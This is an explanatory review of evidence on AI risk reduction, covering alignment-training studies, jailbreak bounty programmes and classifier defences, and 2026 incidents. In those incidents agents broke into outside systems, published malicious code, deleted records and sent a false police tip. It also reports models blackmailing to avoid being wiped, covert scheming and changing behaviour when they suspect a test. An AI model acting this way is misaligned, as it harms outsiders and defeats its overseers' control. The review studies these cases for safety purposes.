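# What work to reduce AI risk has achieved, how large the field is, and where more effort is needed

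## What counts as reducing AI risk, and what would show that it works

AI risk reduction is the effort to make serious harm from artificial intelligence less likely or less severe. Part of it deals with catastrophic risk, the chance that AI contributes to mass death or to a lasting loss of human control over events. University researchers, non-profits, governments and frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models) work on this. They have produced papers, filters, tests, company policies and statutes, but it is hard to tell whether any of these have made a catastrophe less likely.

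Catastrophe could come through misuse, in which people do harm with an AI system as their tool. Someone with no training in biology might, for instance, get a chatbot to talk them through making a biological weapon. Frontier developers take this case seriously. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added protections to new models, because their tests before release could not rule out that the models would help people make such weapons. (The update supplements the International AI Safety Report, a synthesis of the research that the British government commissioned and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs.)

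In loss of control, AI systems do harm by acting against the intentions of the people responsible for them. A small case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was running a security test in a closed environment on an agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little human oversight. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) describes how the agent got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor who dislikes the word "rogue" because he thinks the agent did what OpenAI had asked of it, and cheated. He may well be right, but the incident still fits the definition because the agent went far beyond what the researchers intended.

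In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the term more strictly, for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. They judged in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities for such a scenario. The Hugging Face break-in fell well short of one.

People try to prevent these harms with several kinds of intervention:

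- **Training.** Alignment training is meant to make a model pursue the goals and follow the rules its developer intends.
- **Safeguards.** A trained refusal, or a filter on requests and answers, stops users from getting dangerous help.
- **Testing.** Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do.
- **Interpretability.** Researchers study a model's internal computations to explain its behaviour.
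- **Company rules.** In a safety framework, a developer publishes the precautions it will take if its models reach dangerous levels of capability.
- **Law.** The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, for example, oblige developers to disclose information about risks.

### From effort to less risk

All of these interventions have to work through the same sequence:

effort → output → changed proxy measure → less harm → less catastrophic risk

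The path from effort to lower catastrophic risk has five stages, and any stage may fail to lead to the next. Effort means working hours, money and computing power, and the people in the field can be counted. Effort may produce an output, such as a paper, a filter or a statute. The output may improve a proxy measure, a measurable stand-in for the risk itself, usually a test score. The fourth stage is a reduction in harm in the world, and only evidence of that counts as outcome evidence. The last is a reduction in catastrophic risk.

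A research project may produce nothing usable, or it may produce something that another group would have published three months later. In the second case, the counterfactual (what would have happened without the project) looks almost the same as what did happen, so the project deserves little credit however good the paper is.

An output can also go unused. Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 report that interpretability tools have so far been used little in production systems. More worryingly, the research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning say in *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) that AI companies have often not deployed safeguards on the models they run internally. A filter on the public product does not reduce the risk from a model that a company's own staff use without that filter.

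Most of the difficulty lies in inferring harm from proxy measures. Test results often fail to predict what happens in real use, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". They cite an experiment in which researchers retrained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The retrained models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as the original models on standard benchmarks. Some models can also distinguish a test from real use, which developers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently in the test.

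Training can even improve the proxy without improving the behaviour. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor that text for signs of bad conduct. Bengio and colleagues warn in the November update that if developers then use what they find as feedback in training, the model may learn to hide the suspicious reasoning and still produce the unwanted output. The monitor would then raise fewer alarms even though the model behaved no better.

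Catastrophic risk might stay the same even if harm really does fall. Most of the AI harm that people can document today consists of things like scams and fake intimate images, and a measure that deters casual offenders may not slow a skilled group planning mass murder. Some interventions may increase risk elsewhere. For example, a tool that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers.

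### Why nobody can observe the last step

No AI catastrophe has happened, before or after any intervention, and years without one are only weak evidence that an intervention worked. In a hypothetical case, the chance of catastrophe is 1% a year, and an intervention halves it to 0.5% if it works. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is then 0.99^10, or about 90%, if the intervention failed, and 0.995^10, or about 95%, if it worked. Ten such years would therefore favour the view that it worked by a ratio of only 1.05 to 1.

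Work to reduce AI risk also lacks the control group that a drug trial has. Companies, researchers and governments are changing training methods, safeguards and laws all at once, while models get more capable. If no catastrophe happens, nobody will be able to tell which of these changes prevented one, or whether any of them did. It is easier to judge what reduces smaller harms, because an analyst can sometimes compare one company or country with another.

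Researchers can test only today's models, but the models that worry people most do not exist yet. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear whether current safeguards will be effective enough for more capable models. A filter that works against a model's current users may not work against a later model that itself searches for ways around it.

Waiting for better evidence is also risky. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) relays the panel's warning that clear evidence may arrive too late to act on. But acting early can lock in measures that do not work, and Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers and researchers disagree sharply about how much evidence is needed before passing a law.

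### Which evidence deserves more weight

What remains is indirect. The ranking below goes by how close each kind of evidence comes to showing that an intervention reduced harm.

1. Records of real incidents
2. Controlled or randomised experiments
3. Adversarial tests by outsiders
4. A developer's own tests
5. Analogy with other hazardous industries

Incident records rank highest because only they measure the harm itself, but they are sparse. Bengio and colleagues say that there is too little incident reporting and monitoring to judge easily how much current practices reduce risk. Unlike failures, attacks that safeguards prevent usually leave no trace, and a rising count may only mean that more people have started reporting. Even well-documented incidents provide limited evidence. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) appeared with a technical report and a link to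 a separate investigation by METR, an independent evaluator. Together, these documents can explain how containment failed once, but not how often it fails or whether a given fix has lowered the rate.

Experiments are better at establishing cause. A researcher could recruit volunteers with no laboratory training, randomly give half of them a model with a safeguard and half the same model without it, and compare how far each group gets with a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. Because the groups are assigned at random, a large difference between them can be attributed to the safeguard. Researchers can run similar comparisons on the models themselves. Bengio and colleagues cite work on removing harmful examples from a model's training data, which can block later retraining for harmful purposes ten times more effectively than defences that developers add after training. But these experiments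 still measure a stand-in for real harm. The volunteers are not terrorists, and they can't switch to a different model as a terrorist could.

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and outsiders who do it have less reason than the system's maker to go easy on it. Bengio and colleagues report that participants in one crowd-sourced effort found more than 60,000 successful prompt injections, which are inputs designed to get a model past its safeguards. Red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists, but a failed search is little evidence that there is none, especially if the team had limited access or time. Results also depend on who is on the team, what instructions they get and how many rounds of attack they can make.

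Developers know their own models best and can test them before anyone else. They also choose the test, and that choice can affect the reported result more than the safeguard does. By developers' own figures, attackers who get ten tries at a prompt injection still succeed about half the time. If each try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%, because 0.93^10 is roughly 0.5. A company could then accurately report the same safeguard as failing 7% of the time, counting single tries, or 50% of the time, counting sets of ten. Outsiders often can't check developers' work. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025) describes companies' safety commitments as difficult to verify externally. An OECD analysis of 20 organisations, cited by Bengio and colleagues, found that few disclose their full methods or systematically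 check whether their documented controls correspond to real-world outcomes.

Aviation and nuclear power have long experience with rare disasters, and AI developers have begun to borrow their methods. One is the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. AI companies' frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical limits on risk that those industries use. Analogy with these industries belongs at the bottom of the list because it can suggest that a type of measure is worth trying but cannot show that it worked on AI. Unlike an AI model, an aircraft design stays in service for decades and does not have millions of users probing it for weaknesses.

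### A filter that halves a score and barely changes harm

A hypothetical example shows how much a proxy can differ from an outcome. Suppose 1,000 people a year want an AI model's help with the same harmful act, and all of them start with model A. In its developer's test, model A gives usable help with 40% of harmful requests, which drops to 20% after the developer adds a filter.

This example generously assumes that the test matches real use exactly. It also assumes that 90% of the people whom model A refuses switch to model B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter) without working safeguards. Model B is assumed always to help, and one in ten of the people who get help is assumed to go on to do harm.

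| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's test score (share of harmful requests it helps with) | 40% | 20% |
| People who get help from model A | 400 | 200 |
| People whom model A refuses | 600 | 800 |
| Refused people who get help from model B | 540 | 720 |
| People who get help from either model | 940 | 920 |
| Harmful acts per year | 94 | 92 |

The test score has halved, but harm has fallen by about 2%. The filter stopped model A from helping 200 people, but 180 of them found the same help elsewhere. More generally, if a filter lowers a model's rate of help by *d*, and a share *s* of the people refused get equivalent help elsewhere, the overall rate of help falls by *d* × (1 − *s*). Here that is 20 × 0.1, or 2 percentage points.

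The reduction in harm depends heavily on *s*, which no test of model A can measure. With *s* at 20%, the same filter would cut harm by 31%. If no other model could help, it would cut harm by 50%. That last case matters for catastrophic misuse, since the most dangerous help would probably come first from the most capable model. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A good filter on a leading model may therefore give some months of protection, which shrinks as open-weight models catch up.

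Switching has at least a partial counterpart in the real world. The November update notes that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This doesn't show how many offenders gave up on a filtered service first, but it does mean that even a perfect filter on the commercial services would leave the most common route open.

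### The verdict of the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report and its updates provide the broadest expert judgment on whether this work is effective. In the November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues called better techniques for training safer models and monitoring their outputs tangible progress. They added that it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm, partly because the field has few shared ways of measuring how safeguards perform in real use. In the full report of February 2026, which drew on more than 100 experts, they similarly called risk management techniques "improving but insufficient" and found limited evidence that they work in real use.

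Although their effects are uncertain, some of these measures may be preventing a good deal of harm that nobody has counted. The report's contributors differ on how adequate current safeguards will prove. The report covers only evidence from before December 2025, so it predates the Hugging Face break-in. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, was blunter in September 2026, when he urged governments to act. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that the leading companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions". He was speaking for himself, not for the report's other contributors.

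## Training models to behave well

A language model fresh from its first round of training can only continue text. Its developer has adjusted its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next word well. At that stage it will carry on a racist rant as readily as a chemistry lesson. Developers then use alignment training to turn this text predictor into an assistant that keeps to their rules. Details vary between companies, but the process usually has four steps:

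1. The developer collects examples of good behaviour, or writes down principles and has an existing model generate examples from them.
2. The new model answers a large number of prompts, and people or other models score the answers.
3. A training program adjusts the parameters slightly so that high-scoring answers become more likely, and repeats this many thousands of times.
4. The developer tests the model on situations that were not in the training data.

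If the examples are good enough to copy, the developer can train the model to imitate them and skip the scoring. This is called supervised fine-tuning, and it raises log *p*(*y*|*x*), where *p*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model gives the example answer *y* to the prompt *x*. Training by score, or reinforcement learning, raises the average of the score *r*(*x*, *y*) over the answers that the model itself produces. Both methods make certain answers to certain prompts more likely, without writing a rule such as "do not lie" into the model. The developer hopes that the change extends to prompts nobody thought of. Researchers call this generalisation, and most of the doubt about alignment training is about how far it goes.

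In the early 2020s the scores came mainly from human ratings. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) had contractors rank a model's answers, trained a second model to predict the rankings, and used its predictions as scores. The method made chatbots usable. But raters can reward only what they can judge, and they were judging conversations. When companies began to sell agents, a model could have had a lot of this training without ever practising good behaviour while acting on its own.

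### Reasons and rehearsed answers

Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude, its family of models. In 2025, its researchers put models into fictional dilemmas. In one, a model handling a company's email learns that it is about to be wiped and that the man in charge of the wipe is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of trials, while every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero.

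Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give a longer technical account of the same work in *Teaching Claude Why*. They first asked why the blackmail happened. Their training might have rewarded it by accident, or other parts of the training might have had a bad side effect. They came to favour a third explanation, that the training had left a gap. Nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training had consisted of chats in which the model had no tools to use, so in their view it fell back in the email scenario on what it had absorbed from ordinary text, including science fiction about treacherous machines. As evidence, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more in a sabotage scenario when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

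Most of their experiments started from Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Haiku 4.5, or from the untuned models they were built on. Both had finished their first round of training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so that training could not have included it. The team measured the average rate of misbehaviour across three dilemmas (blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime). Sonnet 4's rate was 22% at the start.

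The obvious remedy was to train on cases like the test. The team generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI with a strong goal gets an unethical chance to achieve it, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI declined, and trained Sonnet 4 to imitate them. The rate fell only to 15%, a surprisingly small drop given how closely the training scenarios resembled the test.

The researchers then changed how the AI in the examples declined. While generating the transcripts, they added an instruction to think carefully about an AI's role, be open about uncertainty and respect rules, then removed it before training. In the new examples, the AI still declined but also discussed the ethics of its choice. Training on these examples lowered the rate to about 3%.

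In the best dataset, which did not resemble the test, a person faces the dilemma and asks the AI for advice. The AI has no tools and nothing at stake. Training on 3 million tokens (word fragments) of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour on the three dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
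| AI declines a similar temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| AI declines and reasons about the ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The quality of the advice mattered a lot. As a last step in making the dataset, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its "constitution", Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and rewrote the answer to fit. Without this step, the rate went back up to 19%.

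The researchers also tested written principles alone, by training an untuned model on invented documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably. None of this material was about blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a smaller Haiku-class model, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through a later round of reinforcement learning.

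A 1% score on a blackmail test is a proxy measure, and results on other proxies are more useful. Kutasov and colleagues ran a separate automated audit for many kinds of misconduct, and the model trained on advice did best. Training directly on cases like the test nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the test but did not reduce it in the audit. The same pattern appears in a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the company trained on test-like scenarios. It almost never blackmails, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaves far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who trains on the test therefore can no longer rely on it to detect misbehaviour, and the model becomes little safer.

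The team cautions that it tested mostly small and medium-sized models on a limited set of scenarios, using one company's training methods, and that it does not fully understand why the documents work. It also doesn't expect the method to stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training reward cheating, a caveat that turned out to matter within months.

### Training against covert behaviour

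OpenAI and Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, had tried something similar a year earlier on a different kind of misconduct. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. They wrote a short set of principles that forbade covert action and deception, and trained two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini, to recall and reason about those principles before acting. In 26 tests that were unlike the training data and covered more than 180 settings, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

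That is roughly a thirtyfold drop, and because the tasks were unfamiliar, it is better evidence of generalisation than a drop on tasks used in training. But the researchers were not sure that their training had made the models more honest. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test of their alignment. The team found causal evidence that covert behaviour became rarer when a model's reasoning treated the situation as a test and more common when it did not. So they could not rule out that part of the drop came from the models getting better at spotting tests. OpenAI also acknowledged a worse possibility, that training against scheming could teach a model to scheme more carefully, which would produce the same low score.

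Both studies found training that carried over to new situations. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was much less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This conflicts with the experiments less than it seems to, because Lindsey was describing how such efforts usually turn out, while Kutasov and colleagues reported what their best recipe could do on a few tests. Their first attempt, which used test-like cases, had the problem he describes, and they needed many variants to find a dataset that did better.

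Later tests for misbehaviour also give him some support. After the progress on blackmail, Anthropic published case studies of frontier models failing in other ways, such as altering records, hiding a code change, or coaching a human colleague to get the outcome the model favoured.

### What trained models did to real targets in 2026

All of the evidence above comes from invented situations. In 2026, models with alignment training acted against real people and companies, and those cases are the closest this subject has to evidence about outcomes.

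The best documented case happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a security exercise in which agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to see the most the models could do. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs the agents targeted real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, did most of this. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it.

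A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no real-world harm. It added that several cases had come close to causing harm, and that preventing it had depended on someone's vigilance.

AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone because, it explained, such instructions had not seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training. That assumption was reasonable but wrong. One mitigating factor is that in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no legitimate solution existed. But in other runs Mythos 5 could have solved the task properly and still went outside it.

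In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI tested whether the model had believed the maintainer was part of the exercise. They replayed the incident in a simulation, restarting Mythos 5 from a point just before the attack. They also edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four pieces added, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked directly, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

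So the model could give the right answer and then do the opposite. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they would need details of the training to check. This fits Kutasov and colleagues' earlier finding that training Claude 4 in chats had not prepared it to act well with tools. It is also a reason for caution about the advice dataset, because training on good advice carried over to short fictional dilemmas, but nobody has shown that it carries over to a task lasting many hours in which cheating is the easiest way to finish.

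Anthropic's own tests did more damage. In an assessment of four other incidents, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into outside systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model stopped once it recognised that its target was real, but in most reruns from the same point it carried on.

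By May 2026 Kutasov and colleagues had applied their methods to every production model from Opus 4.5 on, so Opus 4.7 had presumably had this training. Anthropic first described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude believed it was attacking a simulation. It later withdrew that reading and now says the models were reckless and biased in their reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue. It also found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task.

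In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites outside security exercises, during tests and internal use. Some of the sites were run by American government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude submitted forms it should not have and got around restrictions on access to public data, and that Anthropic rated these episodes as less severe than the earlier ones. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

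In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police a false tip about a homicide. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The harm was small. But Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the blackmail test and is one of only two production models that Anthropic trained on cases resembling it. One incident proves little, but it is the kind we would expect given Lindsey's remark.

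The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face faced more barriers than the other agents, since AISI's had internet access by design and Anthropic's had it by mistake. The harm was the break-in itself, at a company that had no part in the test. If Woodward is right that the agent cheated, the case resembles the others. There is no good evidence in any of them that a model had a hostile purpose of its own. Developers train agents both to finish hard tasks and to respect limits, and in these runs the training to finish tasks had the stronger effect.

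### What the incident counts leave out

The incidents show that current alignment training is not sufficient. They are much weaker evidence of how often trained models misbehave, because the rate depends heavily on the choice of denominator. The table uses AISI's counts, the figure of nine Mythos 5 runs from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and Anthropic's two searches of its own records.

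| What was counted | Runs with serious unauthorised actions | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 in the UK exercise | 9 | 43 | 1 in 5 |
| All seven models in the UK exercise | 10 | 122 | 1 in 12 |
| Anthropic's first search, of security tests with possible internet access | 6 | about 141,000 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic's wider search, of many kinds of test and training | 7 | about 481 million | 1 in 69 million |

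None of these figures measures how likely a Claude model is to attack someone in ordinary use. The UK figure comes from one very hard task with the filters off. Most of the 481 million transcripts in the last row gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone real, so they provide almost no evidence of what it would do if it had one. The most informative denominator would be the number of runs in which a model could reach a real target and had a reason to attack it, but nobody has published that number.

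The counts in the second column are shaky too. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which staff found only while gathering files for METR. The UK runs were not fully independent of each other. AISI found that one agent had left accounts and instructions online that later agents used, so some of the nine bad runs may have resulted from an earlier one.

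A model can also look safer than it is when it is tested in only a few runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions in one of its 35 UK runs, and the remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs, or about nine each. A model as prone to misbehave as Mythos 5 would have no incidents in nine independent runs about 12% of the time, because (34/43)^9 is roughly 0.12.

Nobody gave the same exercise to a version of Mythos 5 without alignment training, and that version might have attacked in every run. Anthropic's reruns of Opus 4.7 suggest that the training has some effect, at least in that model, because it attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

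### Are newer models better?

Defenders of alignment training can reply that Mythos 5 was an unusually bad model and that its successors have improved. There is good evidence that Mythos 5 was unusually bad. It did worst both in AISI's replay and in a simulation Anthropic built to resemble its own incident, where it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In Järviniemi and colleagues' replay, six of the seven models frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The exception was Opus 5.5, the newest Claude model in the comparison, which never attacked.

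Better training may explain the trend from one model to the next. Anthropic added more alignment exercises to its reinforcement learning and found less biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training. This controlled comparison is stronger evidence than the trend itself, but it measured biased reasoning rather than attacks.

The newer models also said more often that they might be in a test. After reading transcripts by hand, Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that this may explain part of Opus 5.5's improvement, since a model that suspects its alignment is being tested generally does not attack. In Anthropic's simulation, however, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the targets were simulated. A model that suspects a test may hold back because it could be graded or go ahead because nobody could get hurt, so its behavior doesn't show what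 it would do to a target it believed was real.

Test awareness appears to be growing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects Anthropic's own figures, which are based on the models' internal activity. Awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or test awareness better explains the newer models' behavior. Settling this would require a scenario that the models cannot tell from reality, and AISI is still trying to make its simulations realistic enough.

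The improvement is not universal either. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their replay of the July incident because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the result.

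## Safeguards against misuse

Misuse occurs when a model does harm by following a user's instructions, unlike the incidents of 2026, in which models attacked outsiders whom nobody had told them to attack. To guard against misuse, developers can keep hazardous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, check who the customer is, and watch for abuse afterwards.

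### Leaving the knowledge out

The first barrier is in place before anyone types a request, because a model can't recite what it never read. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (small next to a frontier model), and kept text about dangerous biology out of the training data for some of them. Their full procedure has two stages:

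1. A program compares each document with a blocklist of technical terms, which another model extracted from about 24,000 biology documents. Roughly 92% of documents pass and stay in.
2. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, scores the rest. Documents above a threshold go.

The classifier needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training. For most of the data, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, about 8% of documents, because they preferred removing too much to removing too little. This must also have removed a lot of harmless microbiology. Even so, the filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge. Their accuracy on questions related to biological threats fell, reaching the level of guessing in the harder of two question formats.

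Those questions are a proxy, and the original set is a weak one. Always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% right, so the team dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. The remaining questions test whether a model knows certain facts, not whether it could guide someone through making a weapon. Several frontier developers have said that they also filter training data, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that none had given precise details of what it removed or how it checked the result.

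### Refusals, and why developers added filters

Through alignment training, most chatbots have also learned to refuse dangerous requests. These refusals need no extra program at run time, and they stop people who simply ask. They can also block useful answers, so *Fortress*, Scale Labs' benchmark on national security risks, measures both harmful answers and needless refusals.

Refusal training is much less effective against jailbreaks, inputs designed to get a model past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet on its own blocked only 14% of 10,000 jailbreaks in an automated test.

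Anthropic responded by putting separate classifiers around the main model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how they were built. The team first wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. They also call this list a constitution, but it is a different document from the one that describes Claude's character. A model without safeguards then wrote many example requests and answers of each kind, and the team trained two classifiers on them.

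One classifier checks the request, and a second scores the answer while the main model writes it. After each token, the second classifier estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful, and it cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also cuts off more answers to innocent users, so a robustness figure means little without the refusal rate.

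### Thousands of hours of paid attacks

To test a prototype, Anthropic recruited attackers through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for security flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated over two months. Each was given the same ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and had to find a universal jailbreak, defined here as a single method that would get all ten answered. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards provided. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report.

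The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on this (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and sent in 113 reports. No report had answers to all ten questions, though nine had answers to more than six. When the team required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report had answers to more than five. One report that had looked like a complete success depended on a mistake in how Anthropic had installed the filter, not on a weakness in the classifier.

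The team also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts with different layers switched on:

| Protection | Share of sampled prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Trained refusal | about 14% |
| Trained refusal and a filter on requests | 2% |
| Trained refusal and filters on requests and answers | 0.5% |

The first figure is low because most of these prompts no longer drew a harmful answer even from an unguarded model. Still, the filters clearly accounted for most of the reduction in harmful answers.

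However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which is too much for a commercial product. The team then trained a more usable version, aimed at chemical weapons, which refused 0.38 percentage points more conversations than the unfiltered model and took 23.7% more computing power to run. This version cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it was not tested in the two months of human attacks. The impressive result against human attackers and the small increases in refusals and computing power therefore come from different systems, which is easy to miss because the paper's abstract reports them side by side.

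In February 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long public challenge in which anyone could try to get a filtered version of Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants then did. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across questions, and that another had found a borderline one. It paid the four participants $55,000 in total.

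Anthropic argues that real attackers would find the filters harder to get past. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a terrorist would have to test it in a laboratory. The company also left the filters unchanged all week, when it would normally repair a weakness. Both points are fair, but the participants had one week and a top prize of $20,000, and a state or a well-funded group could put in far more time and money.

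Sharma and colleagues also argue that a filter that lets some harmful answers through can still be useful, because making a weapon takes many steps. They assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, which matches their most successful participant. If partial answers were worthless, the attacker would have about a 0.6% chance (0.6^10) of getting through ten steps and about a 0.004% chance of getting through twenty. They offer this model only as an illustration. The multiplication works only if the steps are independent and the attacker can't fill a gap from a textbook or another chatbot.

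### A cheaper second version

Further testing found new weaknesses in these filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) addressed them by having one classifier judge the answer together with the request that prompted it. This was more robust but used 50% more compute. They reduced the compute by having a classifier that needs little of it screen every conversation and pass only suspicious ones to a better classifier.

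In the final system, the first-stage classifier is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activity. It computes σ(*w*·*a* + *b*), where *a* is a long list of numbers that the model produces as it writes, *w* and *b* are weights learned from examples, and σ converts the result into a probability. Because the model already produces *a*, the probe adds almost no computation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic on to the full classifier.

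| System | Serious weaknesses found | Attack attempts | Added computing cost (older design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer judged together | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage screening | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

People spent about 1,736 hours attacking the final system. After 30 hours, they found one serious weakness, defined as an attack that gets usable answers to more than five of eight questions. They found no universal jailbreak.

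The refusal rate of one in 2,000 comes from a month of running the filter silently on real traffic, and presumably includes some requests that deserved refusal. The gain in robustness is less certain. If the final system were exactly as weak as the older design, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, but there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using substantial effort and automated tools, although the bounty hunters had found none. The bounty hunters also failed against the final system, but this doesn't show that those experts would fail too.

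### Accounts and monitoring

Unlike filters, which check one conversation at a time, account checks and monitoring focus on the person using the model. A developer can ask customers to prove who they are before giving them access to a model or to a less restricted version of it. This deters people who need to stay anonymous and makes a ban harder to evade. It takes little computing power, but honest researchers have to wait and hand over documents, and some are denied access because they lack the right affiliation. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a variant in which a company trains its model without hazardous biology data and lets only trusted users connect it to a database that contains some.

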